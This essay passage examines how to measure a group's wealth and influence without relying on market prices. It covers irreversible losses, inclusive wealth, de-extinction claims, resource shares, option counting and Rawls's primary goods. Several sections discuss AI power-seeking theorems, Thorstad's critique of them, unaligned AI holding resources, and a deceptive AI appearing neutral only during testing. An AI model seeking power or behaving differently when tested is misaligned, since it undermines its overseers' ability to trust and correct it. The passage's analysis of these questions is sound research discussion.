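Changing someone's opinion about a policy is also different from getting her to accept an authority. Legitimacy matters most when persuasion has failed. A citizen who thinks a new tax is foolish may still pay it because she believes parliament had the right to impose it. If citizens obeyed only the laws they had been persuaded to support, the government would have to persuade each of them again for every law.

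If legitimacy is simply the belief that a government has the right to rule, money can presumably buy some of it, since a government might be able to pay for AI conversations that persuade people to hold that belief. But people usually base the belief on how the government came to power and how it behaves, and they can check at least some of this for themselves. They may also reconsider if they learn that the government paid for the conversations that convinced them, as the public does when it learns that someone bribed the election observers. A government that depended on these conversations would have to keep paying for them and keep its opponents from buying more persuasive ones.

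## Natural and cultural assets that cannot be bought back

A government may regain its people's trust through years of honest conduct, but it cannot bring back an extinct species. Money can pay for wardens and habitat while a species survives, and for schools that teach children a language while it still has speakers. After the last animal or speaker dies, money cannot buy back what was lost.

### Why a loss differs from a high price

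If the price of visiting a forest rises from £1 to £1,000, someone whose wealth also grows a thousandfold can make as many visits as before. She can still afford everything she once could, provided no other price has risen more. But if loggers clear the forest, no increase in wealth will let her visit it again.

Correcting for inflation is unlikely to reveal the loss of the forest. Statisticians can't price a product that no longer exists, so they eventually drop it from the price index. They could use Hicks's method for new goods in reverse, and treat the loss as a price rise large enough that nobody buys. But a person whose goal requires the forest would pay whatever she had for it, so for her the rise has no upper limit.

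Suppose a trust owns a hill with an ancient burial ground on it. The hill is worth £2 million as a place to visit and £5 million as gravel. Quarrying it would gain the trust £3 million, which it could use to treat malaria or buy computer chips. But if its members later decided they most wanted to protect the remains of early cultures, the extra money couldn't replace the burial ground. Selling the hill to an owner who kept it intact would do less harm, because the trust might be able to buy it back.

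Christiano's argument doesn't rule out this kind of loss. If an unaligned AI covers its 1% of the world's land with solar panels, and human groups copy it on the other 99%, humans keep 99% of the panels. They are as far ahead of the AI as before, but they can no longer choose a future that needs wild forests.

Many losses can eventually be reversed, but money alone cannot reverse them quickly. A felled oak wood, for example, may recover in a few centuries if its soil and seeds survive. A trust that plans to last a thousand years can wait that long, but one that must spend its money within fifty years cannot.

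### Krutilla's case for preservation

Economists used to leave such losses out of their calculations. In 1958 John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, and his co-author Otto Eckstein compared rival plans for damming Hells Canyon, on the Snake River in the north-western United States. According to Banzhaf's *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics* (2016), they counted electricity, flood control and navigation, but treated the beauty of the wilderness as separate from economic efficiency.

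In "Conservation Reconsidered" (1967), Krutilla argued that the survival of a wild landscape is part of many people's real income, even if all they want is for it to exist. Destroying it therefore has a cost that a private developer has little reason to count. Anyone who would pay to protect the landscape can also hope that other people will pay instead.

He gave two further reasons to favour preservation. People can still dam a canyon later if they leave it alone now, but they can't undo the damage once they dam it. Technology also provides substitutes for fuel and other industrial inputs much more readily than for wild landscapes, and demand for those landscapes seems to be growing. A dam therefore tends to lose value over time while the canyon becomes more valuable.

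Suppose a dam would bring a net benefit of 3 next year, falling by 2% a year after that, while the wild canyon would bring a benefit of 1, rising by 3% a year. At a discount rate of 5%,

value of the dam = 3 / (0.05 + 0.02) ≈ 43

value of the canyon = 1 / (0.05 − 0.03) = 50.

The canyon is worth more, although the dam would bring a larger benefit in each of the first 23 years. If engineers could remove the dam and restore the canyon at no cost, the best plan would be to keep the dam for those 23 years and then restore the canyon, which would be worth about 66. Because the loss of the canyon is irreversible, people have to choose between the two at the start.

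In a shorter article, Krutilla (1967) warned that a series of separate decisions can destroy every example of something rare. If a country has ten wild rivers, and four-fifths of its people prefer reservoirs for boating while a fifth prefer white water for canoeing, a government that follows the majority on each river will dam all ten. Krutilla wanted the government to consider the rivers together and divide them according to how many people want each use and how strongly, which here might leave two undammed. Banzhaf quotes a similar argument from the American ecologist Aldo Leopold. Leopold wrote that if a neighbourhood has six vacant lots where children play ball, building houses on the first five might count as development, but building on the sixth would be stupidity.

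Krutilla's rule protects minority tastes that people already have but gives no weight to tastes that nobody has yet, even though an undecided group may end up with one of them.

### The value of waiting to learn

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that the case for preservation is stronger when people can learn more before they commit themselves. The French economist Claude Henry showed the same thing that year. Suppose that developing an estuary yields 10 today and 8 tomorrow. Preserving it yields nothing today. Tomorrow its owner will learn whether the wild estuary is worth 30 or 0, which are equally likely, and can still develop it then and gain 8.

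| | Develop today | Preserve today, without learning | Preserve today, with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield today | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Yield tomorrow if the wild estuary is worth 30 | 8 | 30 | 30 |
| Yield tomorrow if the wild estuary is worth 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Expected total | 18 | 15 | 19 |

If the owner won't learn the estuary's value before she decides what to do with it tomorrow, she can expect 15 from keeping it wild, so she should develop it today and get 18. If she will learn it in time, she can keep the estuary when it is worth 30 and develop it when it is worth nothing. Preserving it today is then worth 19, so she should preserve it.

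The difference between 19 and 15 is the quasi-option value, which Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, describes as the value of learning if the owner preserves. He distinguishes it from the net value of preserving, which is only 1 here because developing today yields 18. The owner should preserve if the chance that the estuary is worth 30 is above about 45% with learning, or above 60% without it, so learning changes the decision only when the chance is between those two figures.

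The same example shows how irreversible loss differs from expensive restoration. If the owner could develop today and restore the estuary tomorrow at a cost of 10, she should develop, because she could expect a total of 24. If restoration cost 25, she wouldn't restore an estuary worth 30, since she would be left with 5 instead of the 8 from development, so the loss would in effect be permanent. But if the estuary proved to be worth 300, she would pay the 25 to restore it, an option she wouldn't have if the loss were irreversible.

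The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, stresses in a discussion of cost–benefit analysis that this reasoning requires an opportunity to learn. It adds that spending can be irreversible too, as when a country builds a fishing fleet that has no other use. Waiting can also do permanent harm. If the development is a hospital, patients may die while the owner finds out what the estuary is worth.

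A group that hasn't chosen its goals also has to learn what it values. The estuary might be worth 30 if the group comes to care about wild birds, and nothing if it doesn't. But the group can't compare 30 for birds with 8 for housing until it has weighed the two goals against each other. If it gave birds half as much weight, preserving the estuary would be worth only 11.5, and the group should develop it.

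### Inclusive wealth

Some economists have tried to include nature in the measure of wealth. In 2003 Kenneth Arrow, Partha Dasgupta and Karl-Göran Mäler set out a theory for doing this even when governments manage their economies badly, and Dasgupta applied it to biodiversity in a 2021 review for the British Treasury. Their measure, inclusive wealth, adds together produced capital, such as roads and machines, human capital, such as skills and health, and natural capital, such as forests and fisheries. Each asset is valued at its shadow price, which is how much one more unit would contribute to a stated objective, whether or not anyone trades it.

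Kumar, in *Inclusive Wealth and the SEEA*, a presentation about the United Nations' environmental accounts, gives the mathematics. Social wellbeing from time t onwards is

V = ∫ U(C(τ)) e^(−δ(τ−t)) dτ, from τ = t to infinity,

where C(τ) is consumption at time τ, U is the wellbeing it brings, and δ is the rate at which the calculation discounts future wellbeing. V depends on the stocks of capital K₁, K₂, … that people have now and on a forecast of what they will do with them. The shadow price of a stock is the increase in V from one more unit of it:

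pᵢ = ∂V/∂Kᵢ.

If the stocks change slightly, V changes by about p₁ΔK₁ + p₂ΔK₂ + …, so V rises when inclusive wealth rises at constant shadow prices.

Shadow prices can be assigned even to a wetland that nobody owns, but calculating them requires choosing a utility function U and a discount rate δ. Suppose a country clears 100 hectares of forest and uses the proceeds to buy machines that yield £300,000 a year for ten years. Each hectare would have provided clean water and flood protection worth £500 a year for ever. Some people would add £600 a year per hectare for the forest's monkeys.

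| Objective | Value of the machines | Value of the forest | Change in inclusive wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material benefits, discounted at 4% | £2.43 million | £1.25 million | +£1.18 million |
| Material benefits, discounted at 1% | £2.84 million | £5.00 million | −£2.16 million |
| Material benefits and monkeys, discounted at 4% | £2.43 million | £2.75 million | −£0.32 million |

The country's statisticians could agree about every tree and machine and still disagree about whether it had grown richer.

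International organisations now publish accounts of this kind. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) found in its *Inclusive Wealth Report 2018* that inclusive wealth per head had fallen since 1998 in 44 of 140 countries. UNEP repeated the exercise in its *Inclusive Wealth Report 2023*, arguing that GDP can't show whether a country's development is sustainable. Chen and Managi used the same framework to study 163 economies over 30 years and found that natural capital had declined globally, though unevenly across regions.

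The World Bank's *The Changing Wealth of Nations* (2021) covers 146 countries. According to the trade publication Global Reinsurance, the report found that global wealth grew significantly between 1995 and 2018, while forest wealth per head in low- and middle-income countries fell by 8%. A total combining the two could rise while the forests shrank.

The World Bank doesn't claim that its figures reflect all the intrinsic value of nature or people. UNEP's 2018 report classifies culture and religion as "enabling assets", which help a country produce and allocate its other capital. Under that approach, a dying language that contributes nothing to production has no value.

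Inclusive wealth may still serve an undecided holder better than market wealth, because many goals depend on clean water and fertile soil. But she has no objective of her own to put into the formula. If she uses the published figures, she accepts the objective of whoever calculated them. She could choose keeping her options open as her objective, but she would then have to say which options matter most, because money spent protecting some could not be spent on others.

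### Pricing all the world's ecosystems

Costanza, d'Arge and colleagues made the best-known attempt to value nature as a whole in *The value of the world's ecosystem services and natural capital* (1997). They estimated the yearly value to people of a hectare of each type of ecosystem, multiplied it by the area that type covers, and added up the results. The total was about $33 trillion a year, considerably more than the world's GDP at the time. Costanza, de Groot and colleagues (2014) called this figure an "admittedly crude underestimate".

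In *Why not to calculate the value of the world's ecosystem services*, Toman (1998) objected to putting a total value on these services. People couldn't survive without ecosystems, so any finite total is too low to compensate for losing all of them. A total greater than humanity's income also can't be what people would pay to keep them, because they couldn't pay that much.

The value of one more hectare of wetland is a poor guide to what people would lose if every wetland dried up. It is more useful for small decisions. A council considering draining 10 of a region's 1,000 hectares of marsh can reasonably ask what 10 hectares are worth. But if a hundred councils each use the same figure to make such a decision, together they may drain the whole marsh.

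### Weak and strong sustainability

A country that judges itself by its total inclusive wealth can make up for a lost forest with enough new machines. Economists call this standard weak sustainability. Strong sustainability requires a country to maintain its natural capital separately, or at least the parts that nothing else can replace.

A hypothetical village has boats worth 100 and a stock of fish worth 100. It sells half the fish and buys another 80 worth of boats, so its capital rises from 200 to 230. If boats and fish could fully replace each other, its catch would rise by 15%. If each unit of catch required one unit of boats and one of fish, the catch would fall by half, because the village would have only 50 worth of fish to go with 180 worth of boats.

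Accurate shadow prices would reveal the mistake, since another boat is worth nothing when there are too few fish. But accountants often hold shadow prices fixed over a period so that price swings don't hide changes in quantity, and fixed prices can be badly wrong when a stock is nearly exhausted. Supporters of strong sustainability can therefore accept the theory of inclusive wealth and still doubt that anyone can estimate the prices well enough to rely on the theory.

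How far one thing can replace another also depends on the goal. A treatment plant can replace a lake as a source of drinking water, but not as the only home of a species of fish. The lake's owner could learn from more research how well the plant cleans water, but not whether to care about the fish.

Strong sustainability is the safer rule for someone who doesn't yet know what she will want, but she can't apply it to everything. Keeping every meadow wild would rule out goals that need new farms or cities, and a fund that paid to protect every old building would have nothing left for anything else. She has to choose what is both irreplaceable and likely to matter, which takes at least a rough idea of what might be worth wanting.

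### Do substitutes usually appear?

Experience gives some grounds for optimism about raw materials. Banzhaf describes a 1963 book, *Scarcity and Growth*, in which Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse found that the costs of food and natural resources hadn't risen over time. They thought technological change could overcome scarcity as new resources and techniques replaced old ones, but they suspected that the pleasure people take in their surroundings might be harder to replace.

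In "What's Wrong with Plastic Trees?", Martin Krieger saw no reason why people should find artificial wildernesses unsatisfactory. Sagoff replies in *On Preserving the Natural Environment* that Krieger is right, and that his conclusion shows the absurdity of this kind of reasoning. If nature matters only for the experiences it gives people, a good enough imitation would do just as well, but someone who wants a real forest wants more than the experience of one.

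Substitutes can also succeed because people don't know what they are missing. Children who have never seen a wild river may be happy with a reservoir, but the loss of wild rivers has still reduced what they can choose. Some of them might have come to love wild rivers if any had survived.

### The dire wolf

People sometimes rebuild what they have lost. Poles reconstructed Warsaw's Old Town after the Second World War, and Hebrew became an everyday spoken language again after many centuries. Both efforts depended on what had survived, including pictures of the old streets and a long tradition of reading and writing Hebrew. Nobody could revive a language that left no records.

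In April 2025 the American company Colossal Biosciences announced it had brought back the dire wolf, a large predator that disappeared from the Americas more than 10,000 years ago. According to Colossal, its scientists recovered DNA from a 13,000-year-old tooth and a 72,000-year-old ear bone. They identified 20 variants in 14 genes that they considered responsible for the animal's size, build and pale coat. They edited gray wolf cells to match, used the cells to make cloned embryos, and implanted the embryos in dogs, which gave birth to three pups.

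Colossal says that gray wolves and dire wolves share 99.5% of their DNA. That still leaves about 12.2 million differences, according to the palaeogeneticist Nic Rawlence, quoted in Live Science's *'Our animals are gray wolves'*. Colossal made 20 edits, or about one for every 600,000 differences. Many of those differences may have little effect, so the count alone doesn't settle how closely the pups resemble dire wolves. But Colossal's own chief scientist, Beth Shapiro, called them "grey wolves with 20 edits", though the company continued to say that it had brought back the dire wolf. The biologist Jerry Coyne is blunter in *Colossal Biosciences continues to tout its faux "dire wolves"* (2026), where he calls the pups gray wolves with a few changes in appearance and says that their white colour comes from mutations found in living dogs or wolves.

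Colossal replies that no intact genome survives for anyone to clone, and that biologists don't agree on what defines a species. It also cites guidelines from the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which aim for animals that fill the same ecological role as the extinct ones, not exact copies. But the IUCN SSC Canid Specialist Group, which covers the dog family, applied those guidelines in *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025) and concluded that the pups are neither dire wolves nor proxies for them. The group found no evidence that they resemble dire wolves more than gray wolves, and noted that the mammoths and giant ground sloths that dire wolves hunted are gone. The zoologist who chaired the working group on the guidelines also rejected the claim, telling the Science Media Centre in New Zealand that "for now extinction really is forever".

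Colossal has since produced two more pups. National Geographic's *What a New Litter of 'Dire Wolves' Reveals About the Future of De-Extinction* (2026) reports that the company hopes to establish a population that can breed naturally, but doesn't plan to release it into the wild. All five animals are clones based on two male gray wolves, and the only clone with female anatomy can't reproduce. The company's chief animal officer says DNA from 50 different wolves would be ideal.

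Colossal's plans for the woolly mammoth also start from a living relative, the Asian elephant. In March 2026 the company predicted a first birth in about two years, according to NPR's *Colossal Biosciences breeds controversy while trying to revive mammoths* (2026). Coyne says it has since moved the date to around 2030, and he doubts it will meet the new date either.

Whether money has bought anything back here depends on the goal. The result would satisfy a zoo that wanted a large white wolf, but not an ecologist who wanted a predator living among its original prey, or someone who valued the unbroken line of descent. Future scientists might copy all 12.2 million differences, which would satisfy someone who cared only about the animal's genes, but they still couldn't restore the line of descent.

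The IUCN specialists also fear that people will work less hard to protect living species if they believe technology can reverse extinction. Similarly, an owner who wrongly believes she can restore the estuary for 10 will develop it today, and may permanently lose something worth 30.

Better methods may eventually recreate more of an extinct animal if its DNA survives. People who haven't decided how to use their money therefore have a reason to pay for freezing cells from endangered species, and similarly for recording the last speakers of a language. This may cost far less than saving the species or the language. But frozen cells don't contain what a young animal learns from its parents, and recordings preserve only what the speakers happened to say.

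## Measures that could correct or replace a single money total

A foundation that distrusts market prices can count what it owns in physical units, such as hectares of land or computer chips. It can't add hectares to chips without prices, but the counts limit how far a change in prices can raise or lower its share of the world's wealth. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have also proposed measures that don't use market prices. Most count a holder's options or average how well she could pursue different goals.

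### Shares of physical resources

A resource fraction is the share of the total stock of one resource that a holder owns. Write f₁ for her fraction of resource 1, Q₁ for the world's stock of it and p₁ for its price. She owns f₁Q₁ units, so her share of all wealth is

(p₁f₁Q₁ + p₂f₂Q₂ + …) / (p₁Q₁ + p₂Q₂ + …) = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …,

where a₁ is the part of all wealth that consists of resource 1. The weights a₁, a₂ and so on are never negative and add up to 1, so her share is an average of her resource fractions and must lie between the lowest and the highest of them. Prices affect only the weights.

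Suppose a group owns 5% of the world's computing hardware, 2% of its energy and 1% of its land. Its share of the combined value of all three is between 1% and 5%, whatever their prices.

| Hardware, energy and land as parts of the total value | The group's share |
|---|---|
| 10%, 30% and 60% | 1.7% |
| One third each | 2.7% |
| 60%, 30% and 10% | 3.7% |
| 98%, 1% and 1% | 4.9% |

The same reasoning applies to an unaligned AI whose only asset is a quarter of all chips, and whose share of the world's wealth is 1%, so that chips make up 4% of all wealth. If chips came to make up half of all wealth, the AI's share would rise to 12.5%, but no change in prices could take it above 25%.

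If a holder owns the same fraction of everything, price changes don't affect its share of the total value. At the prices in the first row of the table, the group could sell some hardware and a little energy and buy land until it had 1.7% of each. Its share would then stay at 1.7% even if land became far more valuable than the rest, but it could no longer rise to nearly 5% if hardware did. A fund that owns part of every listed company comes close, though it leaves out private firms, public land and people's skills.

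These limits apply only while the fractions stay the same. If the world's stock of hardware grows fivefold and the group buys none of it, its fraction falls from 5% to 1%. If somebody discovers a new resource that comes to make up nine-tenths of all wealth, and the group owns none of it, the group's share falls from 1.7% to 0.17%. Things that nobody can sell have no price, so they don't affect the share. The share also doesn't measure amounts, since a group with 2% of everything still has 2% after half the world's forests burn down.

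The calculation needs a list of resources and a physical total for each. Choosing the list requires a judgement of value. Leaving out wild forests, for example, assumes that they don't matter. The list must also specify what counts as a single resource. If a quarter of all hardware is new and the rest is nearly obsolete, the group's 5% could consist of 20% of the new hardware and none of the old. Listing new and old hardware separately widens the possible range of the group's share from 1–5% to 0–20%.

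### Counting options

Another way to avoid prices is to count what a person can choose. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu showed that three simple assumptions lead to exactly this. They assumed that:

- any two sets with only one option each give equal freedom
- a set of two options gives more freedom than either option alone
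- adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which gives more freedom.

Suppose one traveller can only take a train and another can only take a bus. They have equal freedom, and still do if each also gets a bicycle. Repeating this argument shows that all sets with the same number of options offer equal freedom. Adding the assumption that two options offer more freedom than one means that larger sets offer more freedom than smaller ones, so sets can only be ranked by their number of options.

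Pattanaik and Xu recognised that this result is hard to accept. If we count options, a person who can travel only by train has as much freedom as one who can travel only in a blue car. If each gains a red car, they still count as equally free, although a train and a car offer a more meaningful choice than two cars of different colours. Amartya Sen objected that counting also makes three terrible options as good as three excellent ones. Someone who doesn't know her goals can't always tell which options are terrible, but she can usually rule some out.

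The method ranks the two budgets already discussed, a wealth of 100 when goods A and B each cost 1 and a wealth of 120 when A costs 0.5 and B costs 2. If both goods come in whole units, the earlier budget allows 5,151 bundles and the later one 7,381. If B comes in blue and red at the same price, the earlier budget allows 176,851 bundles and the later one 153,171, so the ranking reverses although neither buyer's wealth has changed.

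If people can buy any fraction of a unit, the natural replacement for counting is the volume of the budget set, which for n goods is

Wⁿ / (n! × p₁p₂…pₙ).

Ranking budget sets by volume gives the same order as dividing wealth by the geometric mean of all the prices, which is a price index that gives every good on the list equal weight. Splitting B into two colours raises its total weight from a half to two-thirds, which is enough to make the later buyer look poorer. The measure uses only prices, wealth and a list of goods, but whoever writes the list decides how much each kind of good counts.

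### Averaging over possible goals

The economist David Kreps started from people's wish to keep their options open. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), he considered a person who ranks menus today and will choose from one of them later, without knowing what she will want by then. He assumed that she can rank all menus consistently and never prefers a menu to a longer one that includes everything on it. He also assumed that if adding fish to a menu doesn't improve it, adding fish to a longer version of that menu doesn't improve it either.

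Kreps proved that such a person ranks menus as if she had a list of possible future tastes, took the value of the best dish on the menu for each taste, and added up those values. Suppose she may want either fish or steak, and a dish is worth 10 if she wants it and 0 if she doesn't. A menu with only fish then scores 10, and a menu with both scores 20.

Her rankings can't show how likely she thinks each taste is, because a taste that is twice as likely affects them in the same way as one that matters twice as much. The method also requires her to have the rankings already. An undecided group would have to make a value judgement before using it, by saying whether it would rather keep the option of saving forests or the option of curing diseases.

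Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use a similar average to define the power of an AI agent. They treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and mention the saying that money is power. In their model, the world is always in one of a finite number of states, and the agent's actions affect which state comes next. A reward function R represents a goal by giving each state a number. The power of being in state s is

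POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the largest total reward the agent can collect from s onwards, if a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now, for some γ between 0 and 1. E is the average over reward functions drawn from a chosen probability distribution. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward for already being in s. The factor in front turns the total into something like an average reward per step, because the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

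Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down can only stay in that state, so its POWER is the average of a single draw, 1/2. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there can choose the higher of two draws, which averages 2/3. With n such states, POWER is n/(n + 1), so going from one option to two adds about twice as much as going from ten to a hundred.

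To apply the formula to money, suppose a holder buys one bundle and keeps it forever. Her POWER is then the average, over her possible goals, of the value of the best bundle she can buy. Suppose she will turn out to want either as much A or as much B as possible. With the earlier budget she can buy 100 of either good, and with the later budget 240 of A or 60 of B.

| Chance that she will want A | Value of a unit of B to someone who wants B | POWER with the earlier budget | POWER with the later budget |
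|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 10% | 1 | 100 | 78 |
| 50% | 5 | 300 | 270 |

A unit of A is worth 1 in every row to someone who wants A. The later budget gives more power if its holder is equally likely to want either good. It gives less if the chance of wanting A is below about 22%, or if success with B matters sufficiently more than success with A. Calculating POWER therefore requires a model of the world, a discount rate, a probability for each goal and a common scale for success at different goals. Choosing the probabilities and the scale involves value judgements.

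Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of distribution matters, since shutdown gives the most power if it is the only rewarded state. They therefore consider every way of assigning the same rewards to different states. Suppose one position leads only to state 1, another leads to a choice between states 2 and 3, and the three rewards are 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to assign them. The first position is better in the two that give state 1 the reward of 10, and the second is better in the other four. More generally, they prove that if one position's options include a copy of another's under different labels, the first position has more POWER than the second at least as often as it has less.

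This method avoids choosing a distribution, but it gives every reassignment equal weight. Turner and colleagues admit in a footnote that some may be more likely than others in practice. When a holder makes a single permanent choice, the method also amounts to counting options, so the budget that allows more bundles ranks higher. Most of the reassignments represent very strange goals, such as wanting 37 units of A and 12 of B but having no use for 38 and 12.

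Turner suggested on the podcast AXRP that an agent's power will often be similar across goals, because its ability to do one thing usually goes along with its ability to do another. For example, dying prevents both, and moving faster helps with both. He had used this idea in a method that discourages an AI from changing how well it could pursue other, randomly chosen goals. In later experiments in larger simulated worlds, one such goal was enough for good results. This suggests that a rough measure of power may not need a complete list of goals, at least in worlds where few goals compete for scarce resources.

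But the interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that the random goals must concern the right kind of thing, since a goal about the position of every molecule in a room has little to do with what people want. Turner agreed that the goals should resemble useful ones, for instance by describing the world in terms of objects. An undecided holder can choose goals this way too, but must first decide which features of the world people could reasonably care about.

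### What Thorstad thinks the theorems miss

Some researchers cite theorems like these to argue that advanced AI systems will seek power and permanently disempower humanity. *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2024), argues that the theorems give this conclusion little support. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Similarly, even if power is useful for most goals, an agent may not pursue it when doing so would harm other things it cares about.

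Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. Suppose someone can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most random reassignments of the acts' true moral values would favour one of the three bad acts, but this is no reason to expect a person with ordinary morals to harm her. He thinks counting reward functions is an equally unsafe way to predict what an AI will do, because its designers will try to choose a good reward function.

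These objections are to a prediction about AI. A trustee who only wants to measure her position can accept them, and the theorems fit her situation better in one respect, because nobody has chosen her goals yet. But another of Thorstad's examples is as much a problem for her as for the prediction. He imagines replacing the single state that represents shutdown with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move freely but can never leave, and it does only harmless things such as counting sheep.

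If Dreamland has 100 states with independent rewards, and the agent can stay in whichever it likes best, entering it gives a POWER of about 0.99. A room with two such states gives only 0.67. If all the Dreamland states always have the same reward, the figure falls to 0.5, the same as for shutdown. Thorstad argues that a sophisticated agent would probably see that the states of Dreamland are much alike, in which case the number of states isn't a good guide to what the agent will do. If the agent would enter Dreamland anyway, people could protect themselves from a dangerous AI by offering it a Dreamland.

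The trustee can avoid the problem by using a distribution that gives similar rewards to similar states, but she then has to decide which states count as similar. Two species of beetle may be interchangeable to most people but not to an entomologist. If the trustee treats them as the same, she assumes that she won't come to care about the difference.

### Testing a tool instead of a holding

The AI researcher Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, applies the idea of neutrality to the methods an AI uses to pursue goals. He calls a method value-neutral if it doesn't help some goals more than others. To measure this, he takes each goal in some set, calculates how much better the goal does if the AI pursues it than if the AI does nothing, and finds the standard deviation of these gains, which measures how widely they are spread:

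spread = standard deviation over goals u of [Vᵤ(AI pursues u) − Vᵤ(AI does nothing)].

A small spread means the method is nearly neutral. If it adds 10 to each of two goals, the spread is 0, and if it adds 18 to one and 2 to the other, the spread is 8. A method that adds nothing to either also has a spread of 0, so a neutral method may still be useless.

The measure therefore tests whether giving everyone the same tool would change how influence is divided among them, and can't show how much influence a holder has. Suppose two groups are equally wealthy, one wanting profit and the other wanting healthy forests, and both use the same AI, which faithfully does what it is asked. If the AI increases profits by 10% a year and forest health by 5%, after twenty years the first group has multiplied what it wants by 6.7 and the second by 2.7. If each reinvests its gains, the first group's share of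 the total rises from 50% to about 72%.

Hubinger thinks something like this is a real danger, because AI systems may be better at achieving goals that are easy to specify than at achieving other things people value. A group that hasn't decided on its goals faces the same problem. If an AI is much better at increasing the group's bank balance than its other resources, the group may be well prepared for only some of the goals it might choose. Christiano's assumption requires tools that work about equally well for different purposes, and enough resources to use them.

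Hubinger's measure needs a set that includes every goal people might care about, and a way to compare gains on different goals. A commenter noted that including an impossible goal makes every method look biased. For example, no AI can build a perpetual motion machine, so an AI that adds 10 paperclips still adds 0 perpetual motion machines, which gives it a spread of 5.

Hubinger later suggested scoring each result by how rarely a randomly chosen action would do as well. If only one action in 1,024 would do as well, the AI scores 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power. This puts easy and hard goals on the same scale, but it requires a probability for each action. It also still doesn't work for an impossible goal, because every action does equally badly.

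Another commenter worried that a deceptive AI might appear neutral only during testing. Hubinger replied that he wants to examine the algorithm inside the AI instead of its output, but conceded that an AI that plans ahead could still deceive testers this way.

### Primary goods

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls proposed comparing how well off people are by their share of primary goods, which are things a rational person would want more of, whatever else she wanted. He chose them so that the comparison would not rely on any one view of a good life. His list includes rights and liberties, opportunities and powers, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect, so it covers some things that a total at market prices leaves out.

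Kenneth Arrow pointed out in a 1973 article that Rawls still needs an index of primary goods. Suppose one person has £1 million and no right to vote, and another has £100,000 and full political rights. To say which has more primary goods, Rawls must decide how much money a vote is worth. Arrow thought this was in principle as hard as comparing people's happiness, the problem that primary goods were supposed to avoid.

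Rawls reduced the difficulty by giving equal basic liberties priority over income and wealth, so that no amount of money makes up for losing them. He needed an index mainly to identify the worst-off people and improve their position, and he proposed asking which mixture of goods it would be rational for them to prefer. This approach is less helpful for comparing two powerful coalitions, since neither is badly off and each may have more of some goods than the other.

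Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that primary goods aren't equally useful for all goals. They suit people with individual plans for their lives better than people who think a good life requires a particular kind of society. Rawls later justified his list of primary goods by what free and equal citizens need, so the list explicitly depends on a political ideal. It may still be good for a democratic state, but a group deciding whether to favour democracy can't treat it as neutral.

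In his 1979 lecture "Equality of What?", Sen objected that people differ in what they can do with the same goods. Suppose two people each have £20,000 a year, but one must spend £8,000 on equipment and assistance to get around as easily as the other does for free. They are equal by a count of primary goods. Sen proposed comparing capabilities instead, meaning what a person is able to do and be.

Differences of this kind could matter a great deal between humans and AI systems. If humans own 95% of the world's chips and an AI owns 5%, but the AI gets thirty times as much useful work from each chip, it does about 61% of all the useful work. Resource fractions would not reflect this advantage, and neither would prices if the AI's software weren't for sale. Christiano's own first worry about strategy-stealing is similarly that people who can't align powerful AI may be unable to use their resources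 as effectively as an unaligned system uses its own.

Measuring capabilities requires finding out what each holder can do with her resources, then deciding which abilities matter and how much. Sen left much of that decision to public discussion, while the philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed a list of ten central capabilities. A group that hasn't chosen its goals can use such a list, but in choosing the list it partly chooses its goals.

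### Letting an AI value the resources

An undecided group could replace market prices with valuations from the AI that Christiano imagines, which would know as much about useful resources as any unaligned AI. These valuations would be shadow prices, measuring how much an extra unit of each resource would add to the group's flexible influence. They could therefore cover reputation, strategic locations and other things that nobody sells, and could account for later changes in technology better than today's traders do.

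Wei Dai doubted that an AI could work out such valuations by borrowing an unaligned AI's methods. An unaligned AI looks for the best way to achieve a particular long-term goal, rather than trying to acquire influence in general. An AI that serves undecided people has no final goal to plan for, so it would need a substitute goal to use the same planning method.

Christiano replied that this is exactly the strategy-stealing assumption, that people can turn good plans for shaping the long run into plans for acquiring flexible influence. Even an AI that understood nothing about its user could look for strategies that help with a variety of long-term goals. It could get into a good position first and ask the user later what to do with it.

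Wei Dai's counterexample is a game of chess against a superhuman AI. He might know that his opponent is gaining better positions, but knowing this wouldn't help him gain them himself. He could only respond by letting his own AI make every move, with winning as its goal.

Chess also shows why a fixed goal makes valuation easier. Players commonly value a queen at nine pawns and a rook at five, and these values are useful because both players are trying to checkmate their opponent. The same values are badly misleading in losing chess, where a player wins by getting rid of all her pieces. Someone who had to collect pieces before learning which game she would play couldn't use either game's values without guessing how likely each game was.

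Christiano's AI would face the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Greater intelligence would help it predict how useful a chip or a hectare of forest would be for each goal, but it would still need to know how much weight to give each goal. Christiano answers that the AI should act on what its user would want after reflection. The weights would then depend on the AI's prediction of what the user would want, and a commenter doubted that an AI would easily learn the right way to make that prediction.

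If the prediction were reliable, the valuations could be far better than market prices, because they would account for wants that the group doesn't yet know it has. But they may be harder to check than a market price, which an owner can test by offering one unit for sale. If an AI tells her that a friendship with a distant government is worth more than a chip factory, she may not be able to check this until she needs one of them.
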